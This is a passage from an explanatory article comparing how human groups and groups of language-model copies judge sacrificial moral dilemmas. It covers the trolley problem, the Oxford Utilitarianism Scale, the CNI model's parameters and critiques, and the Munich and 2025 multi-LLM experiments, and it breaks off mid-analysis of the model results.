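# How groups of language models and groups of people judge sacrifices for the greater good

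## Sacrificial dilemmas and how researchers measure responses to them

A sacrificial dilemma is a case where harming one or a few people would prevent greater harm to others. Philosophers devised the best-known examples in the 1960s and 1970s, and psychologists have since presented them to many thousands of people to study moral judgment. Researchers now also present them to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. Most of these studies test one person or model at a time. But people often make hard moral decisions together, and those who have discussed a dilemma tend to accept the sacrifice more readily than those who judge alone. Since 2025, researchers have also tested what happens when several copies of a language model discuss a dilemma.

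The standard example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people if it stays on its course. In the switch version, a bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander is on a bridge over the track next to a large stranger, and can save the five only by pushing the stranger off so that his body stops the trolley. In both versions, acting kills one person and saves five.

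A utilitarian judgment favours the option with the best total outcome, which here means throwing the switch and pushing the stranger. A deontological judgment follows a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, even when breaking the rule would bring a better outcome. Here that means leaving the switch alone and not pushing the stranger.

Most people approve of flipping a switch to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but reject pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it, which would also kill one to save five. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and four co-authors (2001) proposed that the push provokes an emotional reaction that the switch does not. They distinguished personal dilemmas, in which the harm is direct and hands-on, from impersonal ones, in which it is indirect. They gave 60 dilemmas to people in a brain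 scanner, with nine people in each of two experiments. Coders had sorted the moral dilemmas among them into the two types beforehand. The personal dilemmas included pushing someone off a footbridge, throwing people off a sinking lifeboat and stealing one person's organs for five others. Brain areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas, and participants took longer to approve of the actions in them than to disapprove.

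Greene called the distinction a useful "first cut". It is rough because the two sets differed in more than physical contact. The impersonal set, for example, included a case about keeping the money from a lost wallet, where nobody's life is at stake. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, by Caviola and Greene, describes a study that isolates contact better. In both versions, the man's body stops the trolley. 59% of participants approved of using a switch to drop him through a trap door into the trolley's path, compared with 31% when the bystander had to push him by hand.

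The exact percentages vary a good deal. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a farming population in Nicaragua, puts the usual approval rates at about four-fifths for the lever and about half for the push, well above that 31%. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas and found the same qualitative pattern in every country, though its strength differed greatly. Comparing a group's approval rate from one study with an individual rate from another would therefore be a mistake.

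Experiments on deliberation compare a solo condition, in which one judge answers alone, with a group condition, in which two or more judges answer during or after a discussion of the same dilemmas. The utilitarian boost is the rise in acceptance of harmful but outcome-maximising acts when judges deliberate in a group instead of alone. Some experimenters ask for a yes or no, while others ask for an acceptability rating of the act, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

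### Why a utilitarian answer does not show a utilitarian

The word "utilitarian" in "utilitarian judgment" describes an answer, such as approving of the push, and giving that answer does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, which is far more demanding. According to Caviola and Greene, a utilitarian must count everyone's interests equally, with no extra weight for family, compatriots or self, and must do the most good possible, which for most people in rich countries would mean giving away a lot of money.

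*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that approval of sacrifices such as the push is associated with psychopathic traits and with explicit egoism, the view that one should look after one's own interests. People also approve more readily when the sacrifice benefits themselves or their own group. Earlier work by several of the same researchers compared approval of sacrifices with signs of impartial concern, such as willingness to donate to people in poor countries, and found either no relation or a negative one.

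Someone who believes in moral rules can also approve of the sacrifice. Many non-utilitarians hold that the rule against harming innocents gives way when following it would be catastrophic, though they disagree about how bad the consequences must be. Kahane and colleagues point out that the philosophers who invented the trolley cases were exploring puzzles within deontological ethics, not designing a test to separate utilitarians from everyone else.

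*On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) adds the case of someone who would redirect the trolley whether doing so saved five people or only one. In the usual version, where five would be saved, this person gives the same answer as a utilitarian, but the outcome plays no part in it. An experimenter can detect this only by changing the outcome and checking whether the answer changes too.

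So a group that approves of more sacrifices than its members did alone could have changed in several different ways. To tell these apart, researchers mainly use a questionnaire about general moral attitudes and a statistical model that requires four versions of every dilemma.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Kahane and colleagues built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale because sacrificial dilemmas capture only the harsh side of utilitarianism. The scale has nine statements, and respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

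Five of the statements measure impartial beneficence, equal concern for everyone's welfare. One, in paraphrase, is that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need when you could give it to a cause that would help others a great deal. Others concern donating a kidney, or losing a leg to save a life. The other four statements measure instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people as a means to a greater good. One is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it yields the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. In *OUS English Original*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018) interleave the two kinds of statement and tell users to compute a separate mean for each.

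The split between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm is based on data as well as theory. The team started with 94 candidate statements, revised them after comments from 11 moral philosophers with different views, and gave the resulting 77 to 960 people online. Answers to statements about impartial concern clustered together, as did answers to statements about harm, and a single utilitarian dimension fitted the data badly. In a new sample of 282 people, agreement with a full statement of utilitarian theory correlated at 0.37 with impartial beneficence but only 0.16 with instrumental harm (1 would be a perfect match). Only 50 of the 282 scored above the midpoint on both parts. The two attitudes are closely linked among moral philosophers, which may be why psychologists took a while to separate them.

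However, responses to dilemmas do not clearly separate the two attitudes the scale measures. In the same sample, people who scored high on instrumental harm were more likely to approve of hands-on sacrifices (a correlation of 0.32), but so were people who scored high on impartial beneficence (0.21), and the difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant. A higher rating for pushing the stranger could therefore reflect more impartiality, more tolerance of harm, or both. The distinction matters when judging a committee whose ratings have risen, because losing its reluctance to hurt people would be more worrying than coming to care equally about strangers.

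When a language model agrees that we ought to give up a kidney, its agreement may also mean less than a person's, because the model could never have to make that sacrifice itself.

### The CNI model

The CNI model statistically splits dilemma answers into sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* that the model is needed because trolley cases don't separate two things.

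In these dilemmas, choosing the better outcome always means breaking the rule against killing, so nobody can tell whether a judge who says yes cares more about the five or less about killing. Saying yes also always means acting, so a judge who refuses to push may be following the rule or may prefer not to act. To separate these two motives, Gawronski and Ng reverse the footbridge case. The man is already about to fall in front of the trolley, and his fall would save the five, but the bystander could catch his arm. Inaction now produces the better total outcome, while the norm of saving a life calls for action. A judge who would neither push the man nor catch him prefers inaction, regardless of which choice the norm favours.

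The dilemmas for the CNI model include both changes, with four variants of each basic story. In one story, the judge runs a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign volunteer has caught a rare and highly contagious virus.

In two of the variants, the only drug that would stop the virus from spreading would kill the volunteer because she has an immune deficiency. The question is whether to give it to her. A norm forbids doing so. Giving her the drug would do more good than harm if the virus is deadly to children and old people, but more harm than good if the virus causes only stomach cramps.

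In the other two variants, the volunteer will die unless she leaves quarantine for treatment at home, which could spread the virus. The question is whether to take her out, and a norm of saving life requires doing so. Here, taking her out does more good than harm if the virus causes stomach cramps, and more harm than good if it is deadly.

The model then treats each answer as the end of a path through a branching tree:

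1. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences: action if it has a net benefit, inaction if it has a net cost.
2. Failing that, which happens with probability 1 − C, the answer follows the norm with probability N: inaction if the norm forbids the act, action if the norm requires it.
3. Failing both, which happens with probability (1 − C)(1 − N), the answer is inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I.

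The probability that a judge accepts the action is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that end in action. When the act is forbidden but has a net benefit, as in the trolley problem, the consequences path contributes C and the last path contributes (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The norm path contributes nothing because it ends in inaction. The same method gives equations for the other three types of dilemma, and they match those that Gawronski and colleagues give.

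| Type of dilemma | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Chance of accepting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act, net benefit | action | inaction | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Forbidden act, net cost | inaction | inaction | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Required act, net benefit | action | action | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Required act, net cost | inaction | action | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

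Suppose C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5. Consequences determine 20% of answers. Norms determine 30% of the remaining 80%, or 24% of all answers. The other 56% split evenly between action and inaction, because I = 0.5. Respondents therefore accept a forbidden but beneficial act in 20% + 28% = 48% of cases.

Suppose the judges then talk, and acceptance rises to about 60%. Any one of three simple changes could produce that figure on its own. If C doubles to 0.4, the equation gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.61. If N drops to zero, it gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.60. If I falls to about 0.29, meaning the judges have become more willing to act in general, it gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.71, or about 0.60. An experimenter who used only trolley-style cases would see practically the same utilitarian boost each time, and would need the cases in the other rows of the table to tell which change had occurred.

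| Type of dilemma | Start | C rises to 0.4 | N falls to 0 | I falls to 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act, net benefit | 48% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| Forbidden act, net cost | 28% | 21% | 40% | 40% |
| Required act, net benefit | 72% | 79% | 60% | 84% |
| Required act, net cost | 52% | 39% | 40% | 64% |

Judges who have become more sensitive to consequences accept more acts that do good on balance and fewer that do harm. If they have stopped following norms, they accept more forbidden acts, including those that do more harm than good, and fewer required ones. If they have only become more willing to act, acceptance rises in all four rows. A rise in the row for forbidden acts that do more harm than good is probably the most worrying, because it means the judges accept more killing without a greater benefit to justify it.

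Researchers can also work backwards from the answers to the parameters. In the starting column, acceptance is 20 percentage points higher for a net benefit than for a net cost, whichever norm applies. That difference is C, so C is 0.2. Acceptance is 24 points higher for required acts than for forbidden ones. That difference is (1 − C)N, so N is 0.24 divided by 0.8, or 0.3. Real answers never fit this exactly, so researchers choose the values of C, N and I that bring the predicted percentages as close as possible to the observed ones, then check how far apart they remain. To compare two conditions, they force one parameter to be equal in both and test whether the fit gets significantly worse.

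The starting values above are realistic for people. Across eight studies that Gawronski and colleagues reanalysed, C ranged from 0.13 to 0.27 and I from 0.44 to 0.61. N varied most, from 0 to 0.40. In one of the studies, participants with high psychopathy scores had a C of 0.13, an N of 0 and an I of 0.53, while those with low scores had a C of 0.27, an N of 0.36 and an I of 0.59. With these values, the equation predicts that the high scorers accept 54% of forbidden but beneficial acts and the low scorers 46%. On trolley-style cases alone, the high scorers would therefore seem more utilitarian, even though consequences influence their judgments less.

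Shifts can also cancel out. Gawronski and Ng pooled studies that compared asking whether an act is acceptable with asking whether the participant would do it. People asked what they would do were less sensitive to norms, which raises acceptance of a forbidden act, but leaned more towards inaction, which lowers it. On an ordinary trolley case, the two shifts can offset each other, and the wording may seem to make no difference. Opposing shifts could also occur in a group experiment that finds no change.

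The parameters C, N and I describe patterns in answers, not steps in anyone's thinking. Gawronski and Ng state explicitly that a high C does not show that a judge deliberately weighed harms against benefits. The order of C and N in the tree is also arbitrary. With norms placed first, the starting percentages in the table above would give N = 0.24 and C = 0.26, and the model would fit equally well, so estimates are comparable only when researchers use the same order. I is also the least stable of the three. When American online workers took the test twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I. Critics have also disputed whether participants see the same norms in the stories as the researchers do.

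### How copies of a language model hold a discussion

A language model receives a text, called a prompt, and produces a continuation. In these experiments, the prompt is its only source of information about the discussion. To stage a discussion, researchers write a short program that passes a growing transcript from one model to the next. The first model receives the dilemma and some instructions, and writes an opening statement. The program adds this to the transcript and sends the dilemma, the instructions and the transcript to the next model, which adds its own turn. This continues for a fixed number of rounds. The models can all be copies of the same one and still write different things, because a model normally picks its words partly at random and each copy joins at a different point in the conversation.

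Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, ran discussions of this kind with two or three copies over six rounds. They told the copies that the goal was a group consensus on how morally acceptable the decision in the dilemma was. They instructed each copy to contribute a detailed response, adjust its opinion if the arguments warranted it, and finish with a rating from 1 to 7. After the last round, they gave each copy the whole transcript again and asked for an argument and a final rating that the others would not see. In the solo condition, the model received the dilemma and the same scale, and wrote one argument and one rating.

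Unlike a copy working alone, a copy in a group reads other arguments. It is also told to seek consensus, can revise its rating several times, and has a much longer prompt by the end. Any of these differences could change its rating. This is a reasonable first design, but a gap between solo and group ratings does not by itself show that the copies persuaded one another.

Researchers who study people also ask for private ratings. A group member may go along with the others without being persuaded, which psychologists call normative conformity, and asking again in private is one way to check for this. The check is weaker with a language model because the "private" copy of the model is still reading a transcript that often ends in agreement, and the promise of privacy is just another line in the prompt.

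Discussions produce arguments as well as ratings. A stated justification is the set of reasons a person or model gives for a verdict, and its faithfulness is the degree to which those reasons reflect what produced the verdict. People are often poor at reporting what drives their moral judgments, and a language model's fluent argument about the greater good may also be unfaithful. Keshmirian and colleagues use the "mechanism" of a shift to mean a pattern in the models' outputs across conditions, and they make no claim about the models' internal processes.

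Comparing groups of people with groups of language models therefore involves two separate questions. The first is whether their verdicts shift in the same direction and on the same kinds of dilemma. The second is whether, if so, they shift for the same reasons.

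## Human groups: more willing to sacrifice one for many, and why

The main evidence for a utilitarian boost in human groups comes from two experiments in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022). Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes both in detail. The researchers recruited Germans through a laboratory in Munich and had them judge moral stories alone, then together, then alone again.

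In the first experiment, 73 people took part in 16 groups of four or five. Each person first read 16 stories on a tablet and rated them privately, with 90 seconds per story. Each group then discussed eight of the stories face to face. They had three minutes per story to agree on a rating, which every member entered. Finally, everyone rated all 16 stories privately again, with 30 seconds per story.

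In every story, a character breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people, and succeeds. Participants rated how acceptable the character's decision was from 1 to 7, where 4 meant morally neutral. Half the stories were sacrificial dilemmas from Greene's 2001 set. The team wrote the other half to be closer to ordinary life. None of these requires killing anyone, and in some the character does nothing, such as keeping quiet about the infidelity of a friend's partner to avoid disturbing a happy relationship. The boost in this experiment therefore concerns breaking rules for the greater good in general, including killing one person to save many.

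The groups' ratings averaged 4.25, compared with 3.99 when people first judged those stories alone. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.4 times as high in the groups. The difference is statistically clear but small, moving the average from neutral to just on the acceptable side of neutral. The groups' ratings were also lower than those of their most utilitarian members, which averaged 4.76.

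In the second experiment, held over Zoom during the COVID-19 pandemic, 70 people in 15 groups judged eight stories. The researchers had chosen these from the first experiment by effect size. If they chose the stories with the largest boost, a second boost was more likely than with a fresh set. Ratings rose again, from 3.87 alone to 4.11 in groups, but the evidence was weaker. The difference was statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.035), but the Bayes factor was only 1.94, where 1 would mean that the data favour neither a boost nor its absence.

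### When people judged alone again

Before the experiments, there were reasons to expect people in groups to become either more or less willing to sacrifice one person for many. People who uphold moral rules seem more trustworthy, so group members might have condemned the rule-breaker to protect their reputations. Discussion might instead have improved their reasoning or made them less stressed about breaking a rule, and earlier studies had linked both to utilitarian judgments. Keshmirian used the final private round to distinguish between these possibilities.

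| | Group rating, compared with first private rating | Second private rating, compared with first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if people protect their reputations | lower | same |
| Expected if discussion improves reasoning | higher | higher |
| Expected if being in a group lowers stress | higher | same |
| Found in the first experiment | higher | same |
| Found in the second experiment | higher | slightly higher, not significant |

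In the first experiment, people's ratings in the second private round returned to where they had been in the first. The Bayesian analysis favoured no change between the two rounds by about 16 to 1. Ratings of the eight stories the group had not discussed did not change either, so simply reading a story twice doesn't seem to change how people rate it.

Keshmirian takes this as a sign of normative conformity. Someone persuaded by a good argument should still hold the new view in private a few minutes later. These participants agreed to a rating of, say, 5 and then privately went back to 4, which looks more like a compromise than a change of mind.

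That reading is reasonable, but with 30 seconds per story, some participants may simply have repeated the answer they remembered giving. Conformity can also explain why members accept a rating they don't believe in, but not why the rating drifts upwards. A group that follows its majority should become more utilitarian only if most members lean that way, and less so if they don't. In the first experiment, the majority's initial leaning did predict each group's verdict, but the shift towards utilitarian ratings was additional to this effect. Evidence from people judging alone makes the upward drift even harder to attribute to conformity. Bostyn and Roets (2017), whose work Keshmirian discusses, told participants what share of other people favoured each option. Participants moved towards a deontological majority but not towards a utilitarian one.

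Ratings also returned less fully to their starting level in the second experiment. The last private ratings averaged 4.01, closer to the group average (4.11) than to the first private average (3.87), but not significantly different from either. This result is consistent with a boost that disappears in private or one that partly lasts.

*Compromising on Moral Issues*, which Germar presented at a 2025 conference, reports two preregistered studies that used the same three rounds but found evidence against a utilitarian boost. In ten dilemmas, participants rated whether the utilitarian and deontological options were each morally acceptable and, separately, whether each was morally required. In groups, they rated both options as more acceptable and less required. Germar calls this agreeing on the least common denominator. A group that can't settle whether to push the stranger can still agree that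 pushing and refusing are both permissible and that neither is a duty.

This is a serious problem for the Munich experiments because the character in their stories always makes the utilitarian choice, and participants rated only that choice. A group that had become more lenient about everything would have produced the same rise in ratings. Germar also found that group verdicts moved further towards the majority's side, and that these verdicts changed what people said in private afterwards. If that holds up, at least some group members are being persuaded.

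### Stress, responsibility, connection and argument

Keshmirian's preferred explanation is that being in a group reduces stress. Breaking a moral rule feels bad even when the outcome is good, and people may find it easier to approve of doing so when others share the discomfort. Studies of individuals lend this some support. Perkins and colleagues (2013) found that healthy volunteers made more utilitarian judgments after taking the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam. In other experiments, people made fewer utilitarian judgments when they were stressed about having to give a public speech.

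To test the stress explanation, the second experiment included a ten-question anxiety questionnaire after each round. Anxiety was 3.7 points lower after the group round than after the first private round, as the explanation predicts. But it fell another 3.5 points by the end of the second private round. If calm makes people more utilitarian, their ratings should have been highest then, but they fell slightly. Keshmirian suggests that the calm from the discussion carried over, but does not explain why the ratings fell.

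Anxiety may have fallen simply because everyone went through the rounds in the same order, and people tend to relax as a task becomes familiar. A comparison group that judged the stories alone three times would have shown how much of the fall came from being in a group. Keshmirian also notes that the preregistered hypotheses covered reputation and reasoning but not stress. Stress may still be the cause, but the evidence for it is weaker than the word "probably" in the thesis's abstract suggests.

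A closely related explanation is that groups share responsibility, so no single member has to take sole responsibility for the decision. People lie more in groups, and when researchers asked them why, they mentioned feeling less responsible rather than wanting to help their teammates. Groups of three also break fairness norms more often than individuals do when dividing resources. Group members may be right to expect less blame, since another part of the thesis shows that people want to punish a person less for harm done jointly than for the same harm done alone.

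It is less clear what responsibility the participants in Munich had to share. They were judging what a fictional character had already done, and their ratings hurt or saved nobody, so at most they shared responsibility for an opinion. An ethics committee deciding about a real patient has much more responsibility to share, so this explanation could matter more outside the laboratory than in it.

Lucas and Livingston (2014) offer social connection as an explanation. They found that people in pairs endorsed utilitarian options more often if they felt more connected. The second Munich experiment therefore asked participants how connected, accepted and lonely they had felt during the discussions. Keshmirian found no significant relation between their answers and the ratings, and set the explanation aside. Keshmirian also set aside the possibility that people endorse utilitarian choices to look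 clever, because participants' answers about how logical, competent and leader-like they thought they had seemed did not predict the ratings either.

However, these comparisons were between only 15 groups. The Bayes factors for looking competent lay between about 0.6 and 0.75, so close to 1 that the data provide almost no evidence either way. For social connection, the estimate leaned towards lower ratings in groups that felt more connected, the reverse of what Lucas and Livingston found. I would count that as little more than a failure to replicate their result in a small sample.

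The remaining explanation is that groups argue, and that arguing changes which considerations count. In *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, Curşeu, Fodor and colleagues (2020) drew on research on group rationality, which compares the quality of groups' decisions with that of their members' own. They asked 221 people to decide on ten dilemmas, first individually and then in small groups, and the groups' decisions were more utilitarian. The result depended on how the members were divided beforehand and how much influence the minority had. The majority's influence made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with its strong influence in Munich. The researchers did not ask for private opinions after the discussion, so their study can't show whether the minority persuaded anyone or just wore the others down.

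### Groups respond more to outcomes

In all of these experiments, the character always breaks a norm and produces a better outcome, so a higher rating could mean that people care more about the outcome or less about the norm. Keshmirian acknowledges this limitation.

In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) compared individuals with groups using the CNI model, which co-author Gawronski helped develop. The model separately measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I). Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ from them in sensitivity to norms or preference for inaction.

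In the worked example in the previous section, a higher C reduced acceptance of forbidden acts that do more damage than good, while a lower N increased it. So if Rokosz and colleagues are right, groups should approve harm more often than individuals do when it does more good than damage, and less often when it doesn't.

The result also helps answer Germar's challenge. A group that had only become more lenient would accept the described act more often in all four kinds of dilemma, which would lower I. Leniency can't easily explain a higher C, though it may still explain the ratings in Munich.

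N did not fall in groups, which is evidence against explanations in which groups care less about rules, such as the idea that sharing responsibility makes people readier to break norms. It is also evidence against the idea that company simply puts people in a good mood or makes them feel powerful. Gawronski and colleagues summarise experiments in which happiness and memories of having power both made people more utilitarian on trolley-style cases by lowering N.

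The lower-stress explanation has the same difficulty, at least in the form Keshmirian proposed. In that version, being in a group dulls the unpleasant feeling of violating a norm. That should lower N, or perhaps I if people dislike taking action at all. But in their 2025 work on language models, Keshmirian and colleagues attribute the boost in human groups to greater sensitivity to outcomes.

Stress could still affect judgments by changing C. Anxious people may have less attention to spare for details such as how many would die, and a calmer group might take these in better. The closest evidence comes from experiments on cognitive load, in which people judge dilemmas while keeping something else in mind. In two studies that Gawronski and colleagues reanalysed, C was slightly lower under load than without it (0.18 against 0.21, and 0.17 against 0.21), but neither difference was significant.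 Load did reliably raise I. So occupying people's attention has at most a small effect on C, and there is little reason to expect a large effect from freeing it. A proper test would measure anxiety in groups and individuals who judge all four kinds of dilemma, and would preferably also deliberately raise or lower it.

The exchange of arguments best explains why groups have a higher C, the measure of sensitivity to consequences. Someone in a group of five is likely to point out that the virus causes only stomach cramps, and numbers of lives are easy to cite when others want a reason. But if arguments changed people's minds, the greater willingness to sacrifice one for many should have lasted after the discussion, and in the first Munich experiment it disappeared as soon as people were alone. Perhaps people give outcomes more weight in a discussion than in their private judgments. That would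 reconcile the two results, but it is only a guess until someone applies the CNI model to private judgments made after a discussion.

The lack of differences in N and I also warrants some caution, because failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one. This is especially true for I, the least reliable of the three parameters.

### The dispute over the CNI model

Confidence in the result depends on the CNI model, which Baron and Goodwin (2020) argued does not measure what its labels suggest. Gawronski and colleagues replied to their criticisms point by point.

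Baron and Goodwin object that a reluctance to act is often what makes people follow rules, so it makes no sense to measure it as a separate factor. In a further response, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, they note that people often take the "do" in "Do no harm" to require action or direct causation. Gawronski and colleagues largely concede this, accepting that the I parameter may partly reflect an aversion to causing harm and that the N parameter covers only the difference between acts that a norm forbids and acts that a norm requires. For human groups, this matters less than it might have, because neither N nor I differed.

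Baron and Goodwin also asked participants which response, if any, a moral rule favoured in some of the dilemmas. Many gave answers that conflicted with the researchers' assumptions. Gawronski and colleagues reply that people can act in line with a norm without consciously thinking of it, and that N describes only the pattern in their answers. They add that the model fitted the data in 21 of their 23 published studies.

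A good fit supports the model less than it might seem to, because the data can contradict the model in only one way: each condition supplies four percentages, and the model has three adjustable parameters. The model requires the gap in acceptance between good and bad outcomes to be the same for forbidden acts as for required ones. Individual stories can depart far from this even if the average over all of them does not. In one of the studies, the gap for a story about torture was 49 percentage points when the act was forbidden and 24 when it was required.

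The critics had more success with one story. Baron and Goodwin noted that participants surprisingly often chose the option that both broke the norm and led to the worse outcome. Gawronski and colleagues say that such answers alone don't invalidate a dilemma, but they rechecked their six basic stories and found that one, about an abduction, did not work. Whether the norm forbade or required the act made no difference to people's answers to that story in six of eight studies, and had the opposite of the expected effect in the other two. They now advise researchers to drop the story. Without it, 23 of 24 comparisons between conditions came out the same as before.

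Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, raise a more basic problem with the CNI model. It has a single C for all four kinds of dilemma, which assumes that saving five lives and avoiding mild discomfort sway people equally often. It also has a single N, which assumes that a ban on killing and a call to stop someone else from killing have the same force. To test these assumptions, they let participants skip a dilemma when they felt unsure, an extra response that makes it possible to estimate a separate C for each kind of dilemma and a separate N for each kind of norm. In their earlier work, a version with eight parameters described people's answers better than one with four, even after allowing for its greater complexity. In the 2026 experiments, people also felt more torn in some kinds of dilemma than in others, which the CNI model cannot represent.

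Gawronski and colleagues answered part of this in 2020. They agreed that bans tend to be stronger than duties to help, and argued that the model captures this imbalance in the difference between N and I. Their answer doesn't address C, the parameter that matters here. A higher C in groups could come from a single kind of dilemma. Groups might give more weight to outcomes when many lives are at stake, and so accept more sacrifices, but be no more likely than individuals to reject sacrifices that bring only a trivial benefit.

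In the worked example, suppose C doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, but only for forbidden acts with a net benefit. Fitting the ordinary model to the resulting percentages gives a C of about 0.27 and an N of about 0.24, down from 0.3. Researchers could easily miss a drop in N of that size, so the fact that Rokosz and colleagues found no difference in N counts only slightly against this possibility. Repeating their comparison with a skip option would settle the question.

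### What "alone" should mean

A utilitarian boost is the difference between judgments made in a group and judgments made alone, so it depends equally on both conditions. In Munich, people judging alone read a story and picked a number, while those in a group had three minutes and listeners who expected reasons. Some of the difference could come from thinking of reasons, which people can also do alone.

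Ng, Luke and Gawronski, in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, tested how thinking about reasons affects the judgments of people who decide alone. They asked some participants to think about reasons for their answer before giving it, and others to rely on their intuitions. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, summarises the three experiments, which had 165, 249 and 503 participants and used 48 dilemmas. Thinking about reasons raised N in all three experiments but raised C in only one, and its effect on I was inconsistent. In the third experiment, N did not rise among people who reflected on their intuitions instead, so stopping to think was not enough to raise it. The time people took did not explain the result either.

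Reasoning alone makes people more attentive to norms, which lowers acceptance in a trolley case. If N rose from 0.3 to 0.4 in the worked example, acceptance of a forbidden but beneficial act would fall from 48% to 44%. This fits poorly with the view that groups become more utilitarian because discussion makes people reason more. Groups might look even more utilitarian if they were compared with individuals who had thought about their reasons, rather than with individuals who simply answered. It is also unclear why N was no higher in the groups that Rokosz and colleagues studied, whose members presumably gave each other reasons. People may voice different reasons in company from those they think of alone, or something else about groups may lower N again.

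An experiment could separate these possibilities by comparing groups with individuals who just answer and individuals who first write down their reasons, giving everyone the same amount of time. The choice of baseline also affects any comparison with language models. In the experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues, a model working alone had to write an argument as well as a rating, so its task was closer to that of the people who thought about reasons than to that of the people in Munich who picked a number.

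## Six language models judging alone, in pairs and in threes

After the Munich experiments, Keshmirian and four new collaborators ran the same kind of comparison on language models and presented the results at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemma3, Meta's Llama3.3 and three models from the Chinese company Alibaba (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ). All six came out between September 2024 and April 2025, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026. They are also less varied than one might expect of six models, since half come from one developer.

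The main dilemmas came from Greene's work and were either personal or impersonal. Keshmirian and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and has no legal way to prevent it. The doctor considers poisoning the patient in the personal version, and pressing a hospital override that will automatically end the patient's life in the impersonal one. Because the stakes are the same in both, a pair like this isolates hands-on harm much better than Greene's original sets, which included a dilemma about a lost wallet.

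In the main experiment, every group consisted of copies of a single model, so GPT-4.1 talked only to GPT-4.1. Each copy's standing instructions gave it only a name, with no profession or point of view.

After six rounds of discussion, each copy gave its final rating in private, and the researchers compared these ratings with the solo ones. In both conditions, they used nearly the same wording to ask for "a private, detailed argument" followed by a score, so each copy had written out its reasons just before giving its rating.

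A model's answers vary from run to run, so the team presented each dilemma ten times. The analysis of solo ratings in personal dilemmas covers 32 dilemmas, or 320 ratings per model. Fewer than 1% of the project's ratings were unusable, so refusals to answer can't explain much of the results.

### How large the boost was

Keshmirian and colleagues report the difference between group and solo ratings as a shift in log-odds. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A shift in log-odds multiplies the odds by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the shift.

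In personal dilemmas, the shift was 0.635, which multiplies the odds by about 1.89. If 20% of solo ratings were 5 or higher (at least somewhat acceptable), the odds of such a rating would rise from 0.25 alone to 0.47 in groups, and the share would rise to 32%.

In impersonal dilemmas, the shift was −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.975). The paper's headline figure for all dilemmas, 0.31, is close to the average of these two results, so it doesn't describe either kind of dilemma. In the doctor example, groups of copies judged acts like the poisoning more leniently than single copies did, but not acts like the override.

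The size of the shift varied a lot by model. The last column below shows the effect of each shift on the same hypothetical starting point of 20%.

| Model | Developer and release | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | Google, March 2025 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba, April 2025 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 46% |
| Llama3.3 | Meta, December 2024 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 36% |
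| QwQ | Alibaba, March 2025 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba, September 2024 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI, April 2025 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 31% |

The order of the bottom four means little, because the margins of error are about 0.25 to 0.35 either way. The six shifts average 0.94, well above the pooled figure of 0.635. This difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because pooling combines models with different starting points. That widens the spread of ratings, and the same movement is a smaller shift in log-odds when the spread is wider.

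GPT-4.1 became more accepting only in groups of three or four, not in pairs, so the claim in the paper's abstract that all the models became more accepting in groups doesn't hold for GPT-4.1 in pairs. Across all the models together, the boost in personal dilemmas was larger in pairs (0.736) than in threes (0.554). If the shift came from social pressure that grows with group size, one would expect a larger boost in threes.

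### More accepting, but not necessarily in favour

On their own, the models mostly disapproved of the sacrifice in personal dilemmas. Average solo ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the neutral point of 4. A group can therefore rate the sacrifice as much more acceptable than a single copy does and still disapprove of it.

The regression assumes that discussion multiplies the odds by the same factor at every point on the scale, whether for a rating of 2 or higher, 3 or higher, and so on. We can therefore apply that factor to an invented but plausible set of solo ratings to work out the group ratings, then compare the two averages.

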